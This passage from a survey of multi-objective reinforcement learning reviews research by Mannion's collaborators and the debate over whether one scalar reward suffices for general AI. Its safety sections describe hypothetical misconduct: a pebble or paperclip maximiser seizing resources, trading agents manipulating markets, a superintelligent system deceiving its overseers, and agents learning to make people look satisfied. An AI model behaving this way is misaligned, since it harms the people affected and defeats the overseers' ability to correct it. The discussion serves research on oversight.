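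When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm has to return a set of policies, and it cannot select them by average results alone. For example, a guaranteed (5, 5) has the same average as an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). A user who multiplies the objectives prefers the guaranteed result (25 to 0), while a user who adds their squares prefers the gamble (100 to 50). Hayes's algorithms therefore store the whole distribution of results for each policy.

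They use a form of stochastic dominance to discard policies. With a single objective, one gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each target and more likely to reach some. Hayes adapted this idea to reward vectors and built algorithms for one-off choices, for sequences of decisions, and for teams in which each agent directly affects only some of the others. The algorithms work only with discrete states and actions, and Mannion's thesis had the same limitation.

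### Building up a Pareto front

Willem Röpke worked on a different problem, how to find the whole Pareto front with some assurance that nothing is missing. In his Brussels thesis, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026), he names Nowé, Rădulescu and Roijers as his supervisors and thanks Mannion for welcoming him into his group. Mannion co-authored *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind one of the thesis's main chapters.

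Their method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, breaks the search into a series of problems, each with a single objective and constraints. For the power-station schedules, the algorithm first finds the cheapest, A, and the cleanest, C. It then looks for an efficient schedule with both cost and emissions below 10, and finds B.

B then rules out two regions. Schedules worse than B on both objectives are not worth having, and schedules better on both cannot exist, because B is on the front. That leaves schedules cheaper but dirtier than B, and schedules cleaner but more expensive. The algorithm searches these regions in turn and closes each one where it finds nothing. The size of the regions still open limits how far any undiscovered solution can be from those already found.

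Röpke and colleagues prove that the method converges on the front, whereas repeated runs with different weights would miss B. The proof depends on the solver for the smaller problems. If a neural network fails to find a schedule that exists, the algorithm may close a region too early. Röpke's thesis treats such imperfect solvers separately.

### Learning from demonstrations and by evolution

Junlin Lu, a doctoral researcher in Galway who published several papers with Mannion and Karl Mason, worked on systems that manage energy use in homes. In the thesis *Advances in multi-objective reinforcement learning with applications to energy management* (September 2025), Lu infers users' unknown preferences from their behaviour. A model learns from examples of behaviour paired with the preferences behind them, then estimates a new user's preferences from a demonstration. The demonstration can be imperfect,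 and the user doesn't have to answer questions. Because the method represents preferences as weights, it suits a user who trades cost against comfort at a steady rate better than one with a strict limit.

Lu also used demonstrations to speed up learning. An agent that explores at random may rarely find a reward, and in some tasks it can make a mistake it cannot undo. In demonstration-guided learning, the agent starts from examples of earlier behaviour that show where to find rewards. The examples may be poor, so the algorithm improves them during training. Lu reports that this approach explores substantially more efficiently than existing methods on standard test problems and in realistic energy simulations.

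A separate paper by Lu, Mannion and Mason, *A Meta-Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Sustainable Home Energy Management*, deals with homes where the supply of renewable power changes so much that an agent's earlier training no longer fits. Meta-learning trains the agent to adapt to new conditions with little further practice.

Adam Callaghan's method searches with a population of policies. CRT-AI's *Adam Callaghan*, a page from the programme that funded his doctorate, lists Mannion and Mason as his supervisors. The method builds on evolutionary reinforcement learning, which Shauharda Khadka and Kagan Tumer, Mannion's Fulbright host, introduced in 2018. In their version, many policies attempt the same task, and the better ones survive and produce slightly altered copies. A separate learner trains on the experience of the whole population and improves its policy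 by gradient steps, small adjustments in the direction that raises the expected reward. From time to time, the algorithm copies this learner into the population. Evolution explores widely, and the gradient learner makes better use of each attempt.

*Extending Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient Learning into the multi-objective domain* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, July 2025) presents the first version of this method for several objectives. A population suits such problems because its members can represent different compromises, and a user with unknown preferences needs a range of compromises to choose from. There is no sign yet of a completed thesis by Callaghan.

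## The argument that a single reward number is not enough

Mannion's technical papers deal with particular tasks, such as running a power station. In 2021 he and eleven colleagues considered the much larger question of whether a single reward number is a sound basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They were replying to a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, four prominent researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

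### The claim and the reply

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward can explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. In one of their examples, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location to do well in a real forest. Researchers would not need to set a separate goal for each ability, because an agent in a rich enough environment would need all of them to maximise its reward. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from only a reward for winning. They acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world, and they present their claim as a conjecture.

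"Reward is enough" assumes a scalar reward. It argues that such a reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and it treats multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

The reply is *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which a journal published in 2022. Its first author, Peter Vamplew, co-organised the first MODeM workshop with Mannion. Hayes, Rădulescu and Roijers are also co-authors. The paper does not show who wrote which part. The concern about safety probably began with the Australian authors, three of whom had argued in 2018, without Mannion, that aligning AI with human aims is a multi-objective problem. In a January 2022 post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say that this concern led them to work with the others on the reply.

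The twelve authors accept that reward maximisation may underlie intelligence, and they agree that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others. But they argue that a scalar reward cannot account for all of intelligence, and that using one to build AGI would be too dangerous even if it worked.

Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* instead makes a claim about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues a given reward, and Silver and colleagues distinguish the two claims in a footnote. Several of the reply's arguments concern goals that one number cannot express. These count against the reward hypothesis, but an agent might still become highly intelligent by pursuing a crude goal.

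### Goals that one number can and cannot express

The reply begins with the weakness of weighted sums that limited Mannion's agents to two of the ten best policies in Deep Sea Treasure. However, a scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum. If the four power-station schedules from earlier were subject to a cap of 8 on daily emissions, the designer could wait until the end of the day, then give a reward of minus the fuel cost if the station kept to the cap and −100 if it did not. Schedule A would earn −100, B −7, C −10 and D −8, so an ordinary scalar agent could learn to choose B.

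Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley answer this objection in their post by arguing that a reward that comes only at the end makes learning slow. If the environment involves chance, the agent also needs to know its running totals, and they ask why it should not learn from those totals directly. These are arguments about efficiency, and they concede that slow learning does not contradict the hypothesis.

Their other point is that a reward the designer has already reduced to one number can serve a user who cares about each run (ESR), but not one who cares about the average over many runs (SER). For example, a user who multiplies the averages of two objectives would rather alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) than get either one every day. No scalar reward for each day's result can reproduce this ranking, because the expected reward of a mixture lies between the expected rewards of its parts. The designer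 could treat a whole month as one run and give the reward at the end, but learning would then be slower still.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out exactly when a single reward number is enough. They consider a user's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over them. For one number to be enough, these preferences must meet five conditions.

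| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The user can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change their order | Multiplying two objectives after averaging them |
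| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priorities |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories scales the gap between them by a discount factor for that step | A cap on the day's total emissions |

If preferences meet the first four conditions, a scalar reward exists, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it. If they also meet the fifth, the designer can calculate the reward from the latest step alone. Mertens and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning does this by default, scoring each step separately and adding up the scores. This suits a car's collisions, because many light bumps do not add up to one hard crash, but not a daily cap, where the harm depends on the total.

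The reply also cites strict priorities, which break continuity. Suppose a user ranks a productive day above an idle day, and both above an accident that nothing could make up for. A mixture of the productive day and the accident is worse than the idle day if there is any chance of an accident and better if there is none, so no mixture is exactly as good as the idle day. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that two numbers are enough for this user: the probability of avoiding the accident, and the expected reward if there is none. The agent compares expected rewards only when the probabilities are tied.

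So the reply is right that one number cannot express strict priorities in general, but it is less clear how often this matters. An operator who put safety strictly first would give up any amount of power to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and few operators would want that. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives with no acceptable trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, suppose that whenever two policies differ in accident risk, they differ by at least 0.001, and that output never differs by more than 100. An accident penalty above 100,000 then always ranks the safer policy first. But the designer has to know these figures beforehand, and the penalty may be too small in a new environment where the risks are closer together.

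### Preferences that change

Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists for given preferences. The proof is little help to a designer who does not know the preferences or expects them to change, and the reply's argument is stronger in those cases.

With equal weights on cost and emissions, schedules A and C both score 6, where lower is better. If the user later puts three-quarters of the weight on emissions, A scores 8 and C scores 4. An agent that has kept separate estimates of cost and emissions can switch to C at once, but an agent that has learned only that both schedules score 6 cannot tell which is now better.

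A defender of scalar reward could suggest letting the agent observe cost and emissions separately and telling it the current weights. That would work, but the agent would in effect be doing multi-objective learning. Separate estimates help only with objectives that the agent already measures. If residents start to complain about noise, single-objective and multi-objective agents both need new data. Learning about more objectives also generally takes more computation, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge.

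The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors cover scalar problems but not the reverse. This is true, but an agent with a reward vector still needs a utility function to choose a policy, and once it has one, it too ranks policies by a single number. According to the post, Sutton responded to a talk by Vamplew's group in 2015 by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", and he may have had something like this in mind. In practice, the approaches differ in whether the designer combines the objectives before the agent learns or the agent combines them afterwards.

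### Evidence from animals

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals' many drives, including hunger, thirst and the need for company, do not reduce to one. An animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. Animals have several signals for salt alone, from taste receptors to sensors that track the concentration of the blood. The brain releases dopamine when a reward is unexpected, so dopamine seems to signal errors in prediction rather than act as a universal reward signal. One brain region may compare rewards on something like a common scale, but the value of each reward changes with circumstances, so food has a higher value when an animal is hungry.

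This is good evidence that animals use many signals, but it does not rule out combining them into one number, because a scalar reward can also depend on how hungry the animal is. Evolution offers some support for the single-reward view, since selection for reproductive success alone produced animals with all these drives. An agent with one reward might also develop several drives. Vamplew and colleagues allow for this possibility, but reply that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure and that it is more practical to design agents with several objectives from the start. That is a reasonable view of engineering, but it does not refute the original hypothesis.

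### The safety argument

Silver and colleagues argue that almost any reward could produce intelligence. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and build a corporation. They present this as a strength of their hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the example closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. They find it worrying that a paper calling for AGI to be developed does not discuss safety.

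Vamplew and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, of software agents that trade home-generated electricity for their owners. An agent rewarded for cutting its household's costs might learn to submit bluff bids or manipulate the market. To prevent this with a single reward number, the designer has to foresee each kind of misconduct and weigh its penalty correctly against the savings. The researchers think separate objectives are easier to specify, but they warn against expecting designers to get them right the first time, since people disagree about ethics and their priorities change.

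Separate objectives do not remove the danger by themselves. A designer can forget to include an objective in a vector as easily as in a single number. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of paperclips and safety may still accept a good deal of harm for enough paperclips. Any protection has to come from how people use the separate objectives, such as giving no credit for paperclips beyond a sufficient number, or comparing several policies before choosing one. There is some practical evidence that this helps. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in their experiments on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was sometimes much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one.

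The reply mainly proposes a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent first learns a coverage set of policies. It then follows the policy that best fits the current utility function, and an overseer reviews the results, either after an incident or at a regular inspection. The remedy depends on what went wrong. Suppose residents complain after the power station runs schedule A. If emissions were 10, as the agent predicted, the operator can switch to B without retraining. If emissions were 10 but the agent had predicted 7, it needs more training. If the complaint is about noise, the designers have to add a new objective.

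The agent should also recognise when it does not know which trade-off people would want. The reply's example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should shut down safely if it cannot reach a responsible person, but if the parrot is flying straight at the production line, it has to act immediately and report its decision for review.

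This cycle works only if people notice the harm and can still correct it. Under the reply's proposal, the overseer could also be an AGI that reviews itself or another AGI. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand, and that their approach would not guarantee control of it. They still think oversight is worth attempting, and expect an agent with several objectives to be more transparent than an agent with one. But that transparency depends on the agent reporting its trade-offs accurately, which a deceptive agent would not do.

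Mannion's public position on AI safety is known from papers he co-wrote, such as this one. He was willing to put his name to their arguments, but the papers don't show how he would make the case himself.

### The debate since 2021

Mannion co-wrote another paper with Vamplew's group, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024). It extends the utility-based approach to tasks with only one reward by keeping that reward separate from the user's utility function.

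One example is a mining company that can work as normal or take a gamble that might leave it unable to fulfil its contracts. The company knows the contractual penalty but not the cost h of the damage to its reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work earns 100 for certain, the gamble earns 300 or nothing with equal chance, and the penalty is 20. The gamble is then worth 150 − ½(20 + h), or 140 − h/2, which is more than 100 only if h is below 80. The agent can learn both policies, and the managers then only have to judge whether h is above or below 80. The reward here is a single number, the amount mined. The benefit comes from leaving the utility function unspecified, which suggests that the number of rewards matters less than the title of the 2021 reply implies.

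The 2024 paper also warns that reward shaping may change the best policy when the utility function is non-linear, a problem Mannion had anticipated in his thesis. Suppose an agent's utility is highest when it collects 10 units and falls as its total moves away from 10. If the start state has a potential of 4, potential-based shaping lowers every total by 4, so the agent will collect 14 to bring its shaped total to 10. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective.

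Silver and Sutton, two of the original four authors, have since moved closer to the reply in practice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that a single fixed signal does not appear to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a neural network that combines many signals into a scalar reward according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback corrects the network over time. Silver and Sutton argue that such a system could change a paperclip maximiser's reward when people showed concern, before the maximiser used up the Earth's resources, but admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

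Both sides now propose to use many signals and to correct mistakes as they appear. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the agent still learns from one number, so it may have to relearn when the network changes, whereas an agent with a set of policies may already have a suitable one. But their network could pick out relevant signals that no designer had listed as objectives. Both schemes depend on people noticing problems in time and could fail if the agent learned to make people look satisfied.

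One drawback of non-linear utility functions is that an agent may still need to observe its rewards after deployment. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe an agent that receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance and then chooses one of the same two rewards. Its utility is the smaller of its totals for the two objectives. If it can see the first reward, it chooses the other and ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it can't, it chooses wrongly half the time and its utility averages 2.

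Such an agent therefore needs to see its rewards even after training has ended, unlike an ordinary scalar agent in an unchanging environment. This is easy in a video game, but a robot that learns to fold clothes may get its rewards from motion-capture equipment that is not available where it later works. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. In their example the model would predict the average, (2, 2), so the agent would still not know what it actually received. If a route that always gives (3, 3) is available, the agent should take it instead. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who expect to lose the real rewards to train the agent on predicted ones from the start. The difficulty comes from the non-linear utility function, so a scalar agent with the same function would face it too.

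Training language models with several rewards has produced a different kind of evidence. One reward might be for a correct answer and another for the required format. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of aligning language models with several objectives still reduce the rewards to one number. A common method is to add the rewards and then apply an algorithm called GRPO. It generates a group of answers to each question and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

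*GDPO* (Liu et al., 2026) shows that adding rewards together before calculating scores loses information. Suppose one answer earns 1 point and another earns 0. GRPO scores them +1 and −1. If the first answer instead earns both available points, for a total of 2, the scores are still +1 and −1. GDPO calculates the scores for each reward separately and then adds them, which gives +2 and −2 in the second case. In one of the paper's experiments with GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps.

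Rewards can also change at different speeds. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that the format reward may level off early and overwhelm the accuracy signal. In an experiment in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off while format kept changing. These findings support the reply's view that adding rewards together too early discards useful information. But GDPO still adds the separate scores into one number before it updates the model, so it supports combining rewards later rather than abandoning a single number.
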